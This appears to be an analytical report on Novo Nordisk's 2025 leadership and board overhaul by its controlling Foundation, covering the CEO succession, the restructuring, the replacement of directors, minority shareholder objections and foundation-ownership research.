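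On the May call, Richard Vosser of JPMorgan noted that Sørensen's experience came from the insulin era and the early days of GLP-1 drugs, and asked whether the board needed more people who understood consumer markets. Lund called the question relevant and pointed to Christina Law, a director who had spent her career in consumer goods.

The Foundation had overruled Sørensen himself in 2004, when he was chief executive and wanted to merge Novo Nordisk with the Swiss drug company Serono, which could have moved the headquarters to Switzerland. Kurt Jacobsen, a historian of the company, told Gronholt-Pedersen and Fick that the Foundation blocked the deal to keep the company Danish and that Sørensen was "furious". In 2025 the Foundation pressed the board to act earlier than the board had planned, rather than blocking a proposal from management.

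### The search for a successor

Lund said in May that the board would consider both internal and external candidates. Novo Nordisk's five chief executives so far had all been Danes from inside the company. Six people interviewed by Gronholt-Pedersen and Fick thought Sørensen would use his influence to bring in an outsider. The unnamed source close to the company expected him to look for someone who could revive its American business.

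Instead, the board chose Maziar Mike Doustdar, who had worked for the company since 1992. In Novo Nordisk's *Maziar Mike Doustdar appointed as president and chief executive officer* (2025), published on 29 July, Lund said that the board unanimously supported Doustdar, and the company added that the Foundation "fully endorses" the choice. Doustdar took over on 7 August.

He had started as an office clerk in Vienna, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk names new CEO as the obesity drugmaker cuts sales*, and later ran the company's business in the Middle East and then in Southeast Asia and Oceania. Since 2013 he had led International Operations, which covers every market outside the United States. The division's sales more than doubled over the following decade, to about DKK 112 billion in 2024. But the company's worst problems were in the United States, the one large market he had not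 run, and industry observers had expected an outsider who knew it better.

Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up* reported that Sørensen defended the choice in October, saying Doustdar was "extremely well equipped" for the "very transactional" American health market. Sørensen may have come to prefer an insider during the search, or the six people may have misjudged what he wanted.

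The evidence that he influenced the pace is better. BNN Bloomberg reported in November that he had pushed over the summer for the company to name a new chief executive sooner. The board named Doustdar 74 days after announcing Jørgensen's departure. It had been working on a succession before May, so it might have acted as quickly without his pressure.

On 29 July the company also merged its early research and its later drug development into one unit under Martin Holst Lange, and its chief scientific officer, Marcus Schindler, decided to retire. It cut its forecast the same day, so Doustdar's appointment coincided with a sharp fall in the shares.

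### The September restructuring

On 10 September, 34 days after taking over, Doustdar announced the plan to cut about 9,000 jobs. Novo Nordisk intended to spend the savings of DKK 8 billion a year on diabetes and obesity, including research and efforts to improve sales, rather than keep them as profit. Doustdar called for a more performance-based culture and said the company had to become "faster and more agile".

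The company expected the restructuring to cost about DKK 9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and to save about DKK 1 billion in the fourth. The expected net cost of DKK 8 billion equalled one year of the planned savings. The actual cost was close to this estimate, according to Novo Nordisk's *Financial report for the period 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025* (2026). Without the restructuring cost, operating profit for the year would have grown by 13% at constant exchange rates instead of 6%.

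Lund's assurance in May that the strategy would not change was still partly true in September. Novo Nordisk stayed focused on diabetes and obesity, and if anything the September plan narrowed that focus. But Lund had also told analysts that the company's existing plan would not change, and four months later it was cutting more than a tenth of its workforce.

The company's announcement presented the restructuring as its own and did not mention the Foundation. Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen observed that Doustdar's public comments echoed Sørensen's urgency. Sørensen may have influenced the plan, or both men may have reached the same view of the company's problems. In October, Sørensen said that the Foundation was "fully aligned" behind Doustdar's programme. Lund and the other directors were still in office when Doustdar launched the programme, so the Foundation had obtained a new chief executive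 and a restructuring it supported without replacing any directors.

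## Why was the board replaced, and how was it done?

On 21 October 2025, about six weeks after the company announced the job cuts, seven of the eight shareholder-elected directors said they would leave. They still agreed with the Foundation about the company's strategy, but not about how many directors to replace or how soon.

### What each side wanted

Novo Nordisk (2025) and the Novo Nordisk Foundation published separate statements that day that described the dispute in nearly the same words. The company's board had proposed adding "select, new competencies" while keeping some continuity, but the Foundation's board wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Neither statement specifies how many directors the company's board was willing to replace, so it is hard to judge how far apart the two sides were.

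The Foundation also wanted the change immediately. Sørensen argued that Novo Nordisk's markets were moving too fast to wait five months for the AGM in March. On a call with analysts that afternoon, he attributed the disagreement to "speed and scope" (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*).

According to BioSpace, Sørensen stressed on the same call that there had been no disagreement about strategy, ambition or execution since Doustdar took over. This makes the board overhaul harder to explain than the change of chief executive in May, because owners do not usually replace most of a board whose work they approve of. The directors had just appointed Doustdar and backed his plan to cut 9,000 jobs.

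### Sørensen's case against the board

Sørensen's main criticism was that the board had been "too slow in recognizing" how the American market was changing, and so too slow in getting management to adjust. Hipwell and Parker add that he blamed the directors for letting the company expand too much even as its growth slowed. He called the layoffs "a huge failure," and BioPharma Dive quotes him telling reporters how disruptive it was to let so many people go.

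So he was accusing the board of letting costs run too high as well as losing sales to Lilly. The charge about costs is easier to support, because directors can restrain hiring, and the company decided on its large job cuts within five weeks of Doustdar's arrival.

Sørensen also disclosed that the two boards had at first disagreed about replacing Jørgensen. When the company presented its half-year results in August, they had said they agreed on its future. In October he explained that they had only agreed on "the candidates", presumably those for chief executive. If he was right, the Foundation had to press the directors over Jørgensen in the spring and then over their own seats in the autumn. The best explanation of why it wanted to replace them, even though it liked their latest decisions, is probably that it expected to have to press them again. But this account of the talks comes from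 Sørensen, who was justifying the overhaul at the time.

He wanted "a fresh set of eyes" and "new energy" to support Doustdar. The Foundation and Novo Holdings were more specific in the list of candidates they supplied for Novo Nordisk's *Notice convening Extraordinary General Meeting* (2025). The company would add direct-to-consumer marketing and knowledge of the American drug market to the skills its board had to cover. Novo Nordisk had done badly against Lilly in both areas.

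The candidates did not match the new profile very well. The notice lists skills in each biography, and neither of the two new skills appears for any of the five shareholder-elected directors who served after the meeting. The lists may simply use the older categories and so leave out relevant experience. Britt Meelby Jensen, for example, had once run global marketing and market access at Novo Nordisk. But the departing directors included Christina Law, the consumer goods specialist Lund had pointed to in May. The need for new skills therefore better explains why the Foundation wanted to add directors than why it wanted so many to leave.

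### The old board's defence

The outgoing directors defended their record at the EGM. According to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) EGM 2025 summary* (2026), compiled from the transcript and slides, they pointed out that the company's market value had doubled since 2020 and that net sales had risen by 129%, operating profit by 137% and investment in research and development by 211%.

These figures are very good, but they cover about five years, starting before the launch of Wegovy, and Sørensen was criticizing the board's response to a market that had turned against the company much more recently. The shares had fallen 56% in the 12 months before the October announcement, but they had risen so far before then that the company's value had still doubled since 2020. Sørensen didn't dispute the earlier success, and in the Foundation's statement he thanked the board for its work through "years of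 unprecedented growth".

The most useful part of the defence is that the board had raised research spending faster than sales, so it was at least paying for the search for better drugs. The directors had not neglected their duties in 2025 either. According to the attendance record in Novo Nordisk's *Board of Directors*, they met 18 times that year before the overhaul, and all seven who left attended every meeting. But frequent meetings don't show that the board made decisions quickly.

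### What Lund meant by "governance principles"

In October, Lund mentioned only a disagreement over the board's composition. At the EGM he told shareholders that the two sides had also failed to agree on "governance principles". Gronholt-Pedersen (2025) quotes the phrase but gives no explanation from Lund, so readers can only infer what he meant from the circumstances.

He may have meant the board's independence from its main owner. The Foundation's own principle was to appoint independent directors to "ensure an arm's length relationship" with the company, according to Macintyre (2025), in *Ozempic maker faced with 'meltdown' as directors quit*. Lund was an independent chair, but the Foundation now wanted its own chair to run the company's board as well. Gronholt-Pedersen reported that nobody in the company's history had held both positions at once.

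Lund may also have objected to how the Foundation chose the directors. In November 2025, the Foundation and Novo Holdings proposed the candidates directly, whereas at the March 2026 AGM the company's own board proposed them (Novo Nordisk, 2026). A board that expects to plan its own renewal could easily see direct nomination as a breach of principle, even though Danish law allows it.

Sørensen came close to conceding both points. When an analyst on the October call described the intervention as "a bit of a coup", Sørensen said he would rather not use that word, but that this was not the "procedure and process and governance that we want for the future". Lund most likely wanted the Foundation to keep more distance from the company's board. Sørensen seems to have accepted that distance as the rule and treated 2025 as an exception.

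### How the directors left before anyone voted

After the talks failed, the company's board called the EGM. BioPharma Dive reported that the Foundation had called it, but the company and the Foundation both say the board did. Lund said the directors had considered the Foundation's position and its "control of the majority of votes", and concluded that an EGM was best for the company and its shareholders.

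Lund, vice chair Henrik Poulsen and five other directors resigned with effect from the day of the meeting, about four months before their terms ended. The company announced that they would "not stand for election" at the meeting, which made it sound as if their terms were ending then. Directors serve until the next AGM, which is why Kasim Kutay of Novo Holdings could keep his seat in November without standing. The seven who resigned were still responsible for the company when it lowered its forecast again on 5 November.

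Seven directors announced their departure on 21 October, two days before advance voting opened and 24 days before the meeting, because Novo Holdings has 77% of the votes and they were certain to lose. That left no director whom the Foundation wanted to remove, so nobody proposed a removal motion, and the agenda contained only the elections of a chair, a vice chair and other members.

The directors could have refused to call a meeting, but Novo Holdings could then have demanded one. Under the company's articles, it would have taken place within about seven weeks, or by around 9 December. Refusing would have gained the directors less than four weeks, during which Doustdar would have been carrying out a large restructuring under a board that everyone expected to lose.

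They could also have stood for election in November and lost, which would have shown how much support they had among the other shareholders. By leaving, they spared the company an open contest, but shareholders who preferred the old board could no longer vote to keep it.

Sørensen said on the October call that the directors' resignation and the early meeting were "not of our wish", and that the Foundation would have liked more time to prepare. This is only partly convincing, because the Foundation argued in a statement that day for renewing the board as soon as possible, and it already had a full list of candidates with biographies. But it may not have wanted all seven directors to leave at once. Lars Hytting, head of trading at the investor ArthaScope, told Hipwell and Parker that he could not recall such a large change at a company of this size in nearly 20 years.

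The Foundation seems to have been short of time. It proposed only five new directors to replace seven, and planned to find others by March. The outgoing directors could not stop the Foundation, but by leaving together they could make it act before it was ready.

### Dolsten withdraws on the eve of the meeting

The Foundation and Novo Holdings proposed Sørensen as chair and Cees de Jong as vice chair. De Jong, a Dutch businessman with a medical degree, already chaired Novonesis, the other large listed company that Novo Holdings controls. The other three candidates were:

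- Britt Meelby Jensen, chief executive of the medical device company Ambu and a member of Novo Holdings' board;
- Stephan Engels, a former chief financial officer of Danske Bank and Commerzbank;
- Mikael Dolsten, a former head of research and development at the American drugmaker Pfizer.

Dolsten withdrew on 13 November, the day before the meeting. He cited recent personal circumstances unrelated to the company or the Foundation, according to Novo Nordisk's *Candidate for the Board of Directors will not seek election* (2025). The company published this at 23:38 Danish time. The deadline for postal votes had passed at nine that morning, so shareholders who voted by post could not have known about his withdrawal when they voted.

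Sørensen gave the meeting a fuller reason, an "issue with a former employer". He didn't name the employer, but Bloomberg Law's *Novo Chairman Blames Board Dropout on Former Employer Pfizer* (2025) pointed out that Dolsten had been Pfizer's chief scientific officer and that Pfizer had beaten Novo Nordisk in a $10 billion contest less than a week earlier. The two explanations are compatible, since an issue with a former employer is a personal matter. Neither explains what the issue was or whether Pfizer objected to Dolsten joining a rival.

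Dolsten's withdrawal left the proposed board short of Novo Nordisk's target that at least half of its shareholder-elected directors be independent, as the Danish corporate governance code defines the term. The Foundation's original list had just met the target, with three independent directors out of six, and his withdrawal left two out of five. The Foundation and Novo Holdings decided not to propose anyone else at such short notice and asked the incoming board to find two more candidates for the AGM.

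The board also lost the only new candidate who had run research at a large drug company. After the meeting, Kutay chaired the board's research and development committee. He had sat on the committee before but had spent most of his career in investment banking.

The EGM began online at 14:00 on 14 November, and Novo Nordisk (2025) published the results at 15:21. Despite protests from some investors, the shareholders elected all four remaining candidates, and the seven old directors stepped down.

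### The board before and after

In the table, "Foundation-linked" directors are those who hold a post at the Foundation or at Novo Holdings. Before the EGM, Sørensen also attended as a non-voting observer.

| | Before the EGM | After the EGM, 14 November 2025 | After the AGM, 26 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Helge Lund (chair), Laurence Debroux, Andreas Fibig, Sylvie Grégoire, Christina Law, Martin Mackay | Cees de Jong (vice chair), Stephan Engels | Cees de Jong (vice chair), Stephan Engels, Helena Saxon |
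| Probably independent | | | Jan van de Winkel, Ramona Sequeira |
| Foundation-linked | Henrik Poulsen (vice chair), Kasim Kutay | Lars Rebien Sørensen (chair), Kasim Kutay, Britt Meelby Jensen | Lars Rebien Sørensen (chair), Kasim Kutay, Britt Meelby Jensen |
| Employee-elected | Elisabeth Dahl Christensen, Liselotte Hyveled, Mette Bøjer Jensen, Thomas Rantzau | Elisabeth Dahl Christensen, Liselotte Hyveled, Mette Bøjer Jensen, Thomas Rantzau | Elisabeth Dahl Christensen, Mette Bøjer Jensen, Désirée Jantzen Asgreen, Semsi Kilic Madsen |
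| Total | 12 | 9 | 12 |

Independent directors held six of the eight shareholder-elected seats before the EGM and two of the five after it. Deccan Herald wrote that Lund and six independent directors were leaving, but only five of those six were independent. The company did not count the sixth, Poulsen, as independent because he sat on the board of Novo Holdings. Kutay, the other director with a post at Novo Holdings, stayed.

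The company can count De Jong as independent under the Danish code, but he is less independent than that implies. Novo Holdings' votes decide whether he keeps his seat at Novo Nordisk, and they can also decide whether he keeps his seat at Novonesis. A sceptical shareholder might therefore count only one of the five members, Engels, as independent.

Shareholders repaired much of this at the AGM in March 2026, when they re-elected all five directors and added three. The new directors were Saxon, a former chief financial officer of the Swedish investment company Investor; van de Winkel, who co-founded and runs the Danish biotech company Genmab; and Sequeira, a former division head at the Japanese drugmaker Takeda. Saxon also sits on the board of the fashion retailer H&M, according to Finance News Network's *Novo Nordisk Boosts Board with Industry Veterans*, so she had some experience of selling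 to consumers. Van de Winkel took over the research committee from Kutay. The number of women among the shareholder-elected directors returned to three, after dropping to one in November.

Before the AGM, Novo Nordisk said it intended to have at least four independent directors. De Jong, Engels and Saxon are independent, so meeting that target required at least one of van de Winkel and Sequeira to be independent too. Both probably are, because neither made their career at a company the Foundation controls. If so, five of the eight shareholder-elected directors are independent, one fewer than under Lund. Unlike Lund, the new chair is not independent.

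The changes among the employee members were unrelated to the dispute. Tanja Villumsen replaced Rantzau around the turn of the year. The staff then held their regular election on 2 March 2026, after which Jantzen Asgreen and Kilic Madsen replaced Hyveled and Villumsen, according to ChemXplore's *Novo Nordisk Employee Board Elections Completed* (2026).

### Sørensen's two tasks

The Foundation proposed Sørensen as chair for two to three years. He was to help Doustdar's management carry out its plans and return the company to growth, and to find a new chair who could lead it into the 2030s. At the EGM he called this mandate "very clear". He also promised to look after the interests of all shareholders, not only the Foundation's, and to talk to the minority shareholders about their views.

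His role had grown since May, when the Foundation planned to give him only an ordinary board seat from March 2026. The planned term of two to three years did not change.

His two to three years began in November 2025, so he should leave between late 2027 and late 2028, most naturally at the AGM in early 2028. He is well placed to choose his successor, because he chairs both Novo Nordisk's People & Governance Committee, which helps ensure the board has the right skills, and the body at the Foundation that decides how Novo Holdings should vote. But the two-to-three-year limit is only a stated intention. The shareholders re-elected him in March 2026 for another one-year term, and they can keep doing so every year until the Foundation decides that Novo Holdings should vote for someone else.

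## What did other shareholders object to, and what could they do?

Shareholders other than Novo Holdings own about 72% of Novo Nordisk's capital, but they could not change the result of the November 2025 vote. Several still objected that one man would chair both the company and its owner, that the new board had too few independent directors, and that they had little protection if the Foundation's interests differed from theirs.

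### One chair for the owner and the company

A company's chair leads the board that supervises management on behalf of all shareholders, who can elect someone else if the chair does badly. At Novo Nordisk, only Novo Holdings has enough votes to do that, and since November 2025 Sørensen has chaired both the company and the Foundation, which decides how Novo Holdings votes. He therefore leads the body that would have to judge his work, though its other board members could still oppose him.

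Evan Seigerman, an analyst at BMO Capital Markets, contrasted this with the "arm's length" role that the Foundation describes on its website. He told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that the Foundation's 77% of the votes gave it "carte blanche to do whatever they want". It had the same share of votes while Lund chaired the company, but investors had not seen it use them to replace most of a board.

Mikael Bak, head of the Danish Shareholders' Association, spoke for small investors. He said the association has 17,000 members, most of whom own Novo Nordisk shares. He did not want the Foundation and the company to be "mixed up", and called for an independent chair within 18 months.

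The Foundation's main answer was that Sørensen would stay for only two to three years. Bak's 18 months, counted from the EGM, would end in May 2027. Both sides agreed that the dual role should end, but their timelines differed by six to 18 months.

Sørensen also gave up the chair of Novo Holdings, which casts the Foundation's votes, so that he would not chair it, the Foundation and Novo Nordisk at the same time. Novo Holdings (2025) announced this on 21 October, the same day as his candidacy. His successor, Lars Green, worked at Novo Nordisk from 1992 to 2019 and then became chief financial officer of Novozymes, now part of Novonesis. Britt Meelby Jensen became vice chair of Novo Holdings in the month she joined Novo Nordisk's board. Henrik Poulsen left both boards.

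Sørensen gave up one of his posts, but the leadership of the Foundation and the company still overlaps about as much as before, because Green also sits on the Foundation's board under Sørensen.

### Too few independent directors

Companies listed in Copenhagen report on how they follow the Danish Corporate Governance Recommendations, a code in Nasdaq Copenhagen's rulebook. Under the code's "comply or explain" approach, a company may depart from a recommendation if it explains what it does instead. One recommendation is that at least half of the directors elected by shareholders should be independent. Neither directors with a post at the controlling shareholder nor employee members count as independent.

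With two independent directors out of five after the EGM, Novo Nordisk fell short of this. It disclosed the shortfall in its 2025 annual report and said it intended to correct it at the March 2026 AGM. In the same section, it said it complies with the Danish recommendations because it states which ones it follows and explains its approach to the others.

That account of the rule is correct, but the rule is weak at a company like this one. Comply or explain relies on shareholders to judge the explanation and to replace the directors if they find it inadequate. Novo Nordisk's outside shareholders can judge the explanation, but they can't replace the directors.

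The company's New York listing added little protection, because the exchange lets foreign companies follow their home country's practices, with some exceptions. One exception is that members of the audit committee, which oversees financial reporting and the external auditors, must meet American independence rules. After the EGM, the committee consisted of Stephan Engels, its chair, and Cees de Jong, who were both independent, and Mette Bøjer Jensen, an employee director who relied on an exemption. Nobody with a post at the Foundation or Novo Holdings sat on the committee, although such people held most of the shareholder-elected seats on the full board.

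The shortfall lasted 132 days, until three outside directors, including Jan van de Winkel and Ramona Sequeira, joined the board at the AGM on 26 March 2026. Novo Nordisk counts all three as independent, which brings the number of independent directors to five out of eight. This met the objection about numbers but did not give the minority shareholders a director of their own.

### Who withheld their votes

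The best-known protest came from Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund and was Novo Nordisk's third-largest shareholder. Four days before the EGM, it disclosed that it would abstain, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). It owned 1.79% of the company at the end of June, a stake then worth $5.54 billion. NBIM gave no reason, and the Foundation declined to comment.

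Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025) reported that NBIM planned to abstain on all five candidates, one of whom, Mikael Dolsten, later withdrew. NBIM seems to have objected to the overhaul as a whole, not only to Sørensen's dual role, since it also planned to abstain on Engels, who had no post at the Foundation or Novo Holdings. Bloomberg also reported that the California State Teachers' Retirement System (CalSTRS), a large American pension fund, planned to vote against the changes.

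Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), one of the biggest proxy advisers (firms that advise large investors on how to vote), urged investors to abstain because of "limited transparency and accountability to minority shareholders", according to Asianet Newsable's *Novo Nordisk stock falls premarket as investors brace for contentious vote*. This evidence is weaker than the reports about NBIM, although the advice is consistent with what NBIM did. The article partly summarises other outlets' reporting, and it puts the shares' fall in 2025 at 27%, when Reuters had put it at 51% a few days earlier.

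Glass Lewis, ISS's main rival, sets out its general approach to Danish companies in its *2025 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (2025), but its advice on this vote does not seem to be public. The press coverage also does not make clear how the Danish pension funds voted.

The complaint about transparency had some basis, since the two sides had left much of their dispute unexplained. Novo Nordisk had carried out its yearly board evaluation shortly before the EGM. It gave the questionnaire results to the board and the new chair, but drew no conclusions from them because the board was changing. Outside shareholders therefore had no formal assessment of the directors the Foundation was replacing.

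Some investors supported the overhaul. Markus Manns, a portfolio manager at Union Investment, blamed the company for several "strategic missteps" in recent years. He told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that governance was "certainly an issue", but that shareholders might accept the problem temporarily. By the day of the EGM, just after Novo Nordisk had lost to Pfizer in bidding for the obesity drug developer Metsera, he was also warning against "bold actions or risky deals".

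Three days before the March 2026 AGM, Chopping (2026), in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*, reported that NBIM still would not support Sørensen and would abstain on his re-election, this time citing concerns about shareholder protection. A Novo Nordisk spokesperson replied that the company valued the role of all shareholders in its governance and looked forward to talking to them at the meeting.

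The AGM was about to give the board an independent majority, so NBIM's main remaining concern is unlikely to have been too few independent directors. NBIM's voting guidelines also cover conflicts of interest and accountability, and having one person chair both the foundation and the company raises both issues.

### How much of the minority disagreed

Gronholt-Pedersen reported protests by some investors at the EGM but gave no vote counts. Novo Nordisk has published minutes with voting results for the EGM and the 2026 AGM. But the overall percentage in favour is misleading on its own because it includes Novo Holdings' votes.

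According to Novo Nordisk's *Shares and Voting rights* (2025), shareholders could cast up to 141.17 billion votes at the EGM, excluding the company's own shares. If Novo Holdings' holding of B shares had not changed since November 2024, it had about 109.26 billion of these votes, and all other shareholders had about 31.91 billion.

The calculation then has three steps:

1. Subtract 109.26 billion from the votes in favour of Sørensen, to get the support from other shareholders.
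2. Subtract 109.26 billion from all the votes at the meeting, including abstentions, to get the number that other shareholders used.
3. Divide the first result by the second. The remainder, up to 100%, is the share of the minority's votes that did not support him.

The total must include abstentions because NBIM protested by abstaining. The next table applies these steps to a hypothetical result in which Sørensen received 90% of the votes at the meeting.

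| Outside votes used | Total votes in favour | Outside votes in favour | Outside votes not in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31.91 billion | 127.06 billion | 17.79 billion | 44% |
| Half, or 15.96 billion | 112.70 billion | 3.43 billion | 78% |

Even 90% support could therefore mean that, depending on turnout, between two-fifths and four-fifths of the minority's votes were abstentions or votes against him.

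The positions that investors announced in advance give only a minimum for dissent among minority shareholders. NBIM's 1.79% of the capital was about 80 million shares, or 800 million votes, which is 2.5% of all the votes outside Novo Holdings' control. If NBIM still had that stake in November, dissent came to at least 2.5% of those votes. It could have been much higher, especially if many investors followed ISS's advice.

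### What the law offered them

Any Novo Nordisk shareholder can nominate a director or put a proposal to the AGM up to six weeks beforehand. For the 2026 AGM, the deadline was 11 February. Outside shareholders could have nominated their own candidate for chair, but Novo Holdings would have outvoted them. They could also have proposed requiring the chair to be independent of the Foundation, but that would have meant amending the articles of association, which also needs Novo Holdings' support.

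NBIM was the third-largest shareholder, but it held only about a third of the 5% of the capital needed to demand an extraordinary general meeting by itself.

The minority's power to block changes to the articles didn't help either, because the Foundation could replace the board without changing them. The legal ban on resolutions that give someone an undue advantage might help if, for example, a general meeting approved selling a valuable business to Novo Holdings too cheaply. But the ban offered little to shareholders whose objections were about accountability and concentrated power.

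Shareholders could at least make the company answer questions. In its notice for the EGM, Novo Nordisk invited written questions until noon on 13 November and promised to publish a summary of the answers. Dolsten's withdrawal became public almost 12 hours after the deadline, so shareholders could ask about it only during the meeting, in a message of no more than 2,400 characters.

### Selling the shares

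A dissatisfied shareholder can always sell. The shares traded 2.4% lower in Copenhagen on 21 October, the day of the announcement, according to Fortune (2025). Later that week, Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen reported that they had fallen about 5% since the announcement. Neither figure accounts for wider market movements or other news about the company.

Even if the overhaul caused the whole fall, the fall was small compared with the drops of 19% after the CagriSema results and 23% after the July forecast. Investors already knew that Novo Holdings had 77% of the votes, so they learned only how the Foundation was willing to use its control. Some also thought the old board had done badly. The share price reflects the balance of these views, so it could fall only slightly even if some shareholders objected strongly.

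NBIM sold roughly a tenth of its shares between the end of June and the end of December, reducing its stake from 1.79% to 1.6%. It may have sold them before the dispute began, or for unrelated reasons.

At many companies, a low share price puts pressure on directors because a bidder can buy control cheaply and replace them. That cannot happen at Novo Nordisk while the Foundation keeps its A shares. The Foundation still has a reason to care about the price, because Novo Holdings loses 28 kroner of every 100 the company loses in value. Other shareholders, who could not have stopped the overhaul, lose the remaining 72.

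## Did the Foundation act within its purpose, or like any impatient investor?

The Foundation had the legal power to replace Novo Nordisk's directors, but an enterprise foundation is supposed to use its power for the purposes in its articles. No official is likely to rule on whether it did. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, explains that the Danish foundation authority checks only whether a foundation obeys the law and its articles, and cannot intervene in business decisions. (Steen Thomsen is a professor at Copenhagen Business School who specialises in such foundations, and the Foundation has funded his chair.)

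Defenders of the overhaul can argue that the articles make Novo Nordisk's commercial strength part of the Foundation's job. Critics can reply that the Foundation reacted to a falling share price within about a year, which is what foundation ownership is supposed to prevent. Defenders are more convincing about the Foundation's aim, and critics about its speed and methods, especially in October.

### The argument for stewardship

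The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* list providing a "stable basis" for Novo Nordisk as the Foundation's first purpose, ahead of its grants. They also let the Foundation give up control if that is required to keep the group an "internationally competitive business". If the Foundation's board may give up control for that reason, it may presumably take the much smaller step of replacing directors.

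The Foundation had set out its role as an owner well before the crisis. Its 2019 policy, *Engaged Ownership in relation to Novo Nordisk A/S and Novozymes A/S*, committed it to engaging with its companies on strategy, finances and governance. Its 2020 web page, *Ownership*, adds that they must be global leaders in their fields and should produce competitive long-term results. By that standard, the Foundation had reason to worry in 2025. Novo Nordisk's share of the world diabetes market by value fell from 33.7% to 30.1%, according to the Foundation's annual report, and in the United States the company was doing worse among new patients than existing ones.

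Nobody else could have stepped in, and Thomsen lists the lack of a takeover threat among the weaknesses of foundation ownership. He also writes that foundations typically want to approve a company's overall strategy and choice of chief executive. The Foundation's request in May was therefore fairly ordinary for this kind of owner.

American law takes almost the opposite view of a foundation's purpose from the Danish foundation's articles, which put the success of the business first. In 1969 Congress limited a private foundation and people connected to it to a combined 20% of a company's voting stock, with a tax that can reach 200% of the value of any excess. In a passage that Thomsen quotes, the lawmakers feared that foundations would become too interested in "making a success of the business, or in meeting competition" and neglect their charitable work.

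### The argument that it was impatient

*Novo Nordisk and Foundation Ownership* credits the ownership model with insulating the company from short-term market pressures. In 2025, however, the Foundation seems to have passed that pressure on to the company. The shares began a long fall in mid-2024, and by the following spring the Foundation was asking for a new chief executive.

In the Novo Nordisk Foundation's 16 May statement, *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk A/S*, Sørensen gave the falling share price as a reason for wanting to be closer to the board's discussions. When the Foundation explained the same wish in its 2025 annual report, it mentioned the market challenges but not the share price.

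Novo Nordisk's shares lost almost half their value in 2025, but its sales grew by 6% in kroner and its net profit rose slightly, from DKK 101.0 billion to DKK 102.4 billion. Even after that fall, the shares had returned 13.0% a year over five years, according to Novo Holdings' annual report, compared with 7.2% for its investments outside the Novo group. In the same report, Novo Holdings' chair, Lars Green, said that investing for the long term "enables us to be patient in tough market conditions". He was talking about the investments outside the group, but a critic could fairly ask why Novo Nordisk was shown less patience.

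Still, steady profits don't prove that the Foundation acted too soon. Drug companies can report good profits for years after they start losing new patients to a rival, so an owner that waits for profits to fall may wait too long. A share price also contains information about a company's future, so a long-term owner would be foolish to ignore a fall of more than half.

The impatience argument is weaker for May than for October. In May the chief executive had run the company for eight years, and the board could reasonably conclude that someone else should try. In October the new chief executive had been in the job for only 75 days. The Foundation supported his restructuring plan and, by Sørensen's own account, no longer disagreed with the board about strategy. The Foundation argued that it could not wait five months for the AGM, but it never identified a decision that the old board would have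 got wrong in the meantime.

### What the Foundation stood to lose

An investor who plans to sell soon cares a great deal about the current share price, but the Foundation can't sell most of its stake. Its articles forbid Novo Holdings to sell the A shares, which make up about 86% of the Foundation's Novo Nordisk shares. Still, the Foundation had far more money in this one company than most investors would think wise.

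The next table combines figures from the two annual reports. Novo Holdings values the A shares at the market price of the B shares. The value of the stake at the end of 2024 is an estimate, equal to Novo Holdings' total assets minus its other holdings.

| DKK billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk stake at year-end | about 780 | 407 |
| Total assets of Novo Holdings at market value | 1,060 | 694 |
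| Novo Nordisk's share of those assets | about 74% | 59% |
| Dividends from Novo Nordisk and Novonesis | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Gain from selling Novo Nordisk shares | 10.1 | 0 |
| Dividend from Novo Holdings to the Foundation | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Foundation's grants, net | 8.1 | 10.8 |

The Foundation's stake in Novo Nordisk lost about DKK 375 billion in value in one year, equal to more than 30 years of grants at the 2025 rate. Novo Holdings became less dependent on Novo Nordisk that year, but mainly because the shares collapsed.

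These accounts combine the two companies' dividends, but nearly all the money must have come from Novo Nordisk. Novonesis made a net profit of DKK 4.4 billion in 2025, and Novo Holdings owns 25.5% of it. Even if Novonesis had paid dividends equal to that entire profit, Novo Holdings would have received only about DKK 1.1 billion. That leaves at least DKK 14 billion from Novo Nordisk, more than nine-tenths of the total.

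These dividends rose in 2025 while the share price was falling. Novo Holdings instead lost income from share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares from investors. It normally sells some B shares into Novo Nordisk's buybacks, which brings in cash while keeping its stake at about 28%, but Novo Nordisk suspended its buyback in 2025. Novo Holdings (2026) named the suspension and the weak dollar among the reasons for its lower income. The share price still affects the Foundation's income, because a higher price means more money for each share Novo Holdings sells this way.

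The Foundation's grants were not in immediate danger, however. It gave a record DKK 11.8 billion in 2025, including DKK 0.9 billion of philanthropic investments, and it expected to award slightly more in grants in 2026 than in 2025. Novo Holdings' investments outside the Novo group were worth DKK 238 billion and had returned an average of 8.2% a year over ten years. At that rate they would earn almost DKK 20 billion a year, more than the Foundation gives away. The returns vary a lot and were only about DKK 6 billion in 2025, but the Foundation could have waited several years for Novo Nordisk to recover without cutting its grants.

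So an urgent need for money does not explain the intervention. The Foundation must keep its A shares however badly Novo Nordisk does, which gives it an interest in the company's earnings over decades. This fits the stewardship argument better. Sørensen also had a more ordinary investor's interest, since he was free to sell his own Novo Nordisk shares.

### What research on foundation-owned companies would have predicted

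According to Thomsen's review, foundation-owned companies replace their managers and directors less often than other companies and survive longer. They also spend more on research, borrow less and have steadier earnings. Much of this comes from his work with Christa Børsting and others. The review doesn't give the size of the differences in turnover and survival.

He is more specific about profits and growth. Most of the studies use regression analysis to compare foundation-owned companies with others, allowing for differences such as size and industry. The table gives some of the main results in his review.

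| Sample | Result for foundation-owned companies |
|---|---|
| Companies from among Denmark's 300 largest outside finance, 1982–92 | No significant difference in return on assets, return on equity or sales growth; steadier earnings |
| 171 companies listed in Copenhagen, 20 of them under foundation control, 1996–99 | As efficient as the others in share returns, accounting returns and market value |
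| Danish and Swedish foundation-controlled companies compared with listed Nordic companies, 2003–09 | Listed ones did better than the comparison companies; unlisted ones did worse |
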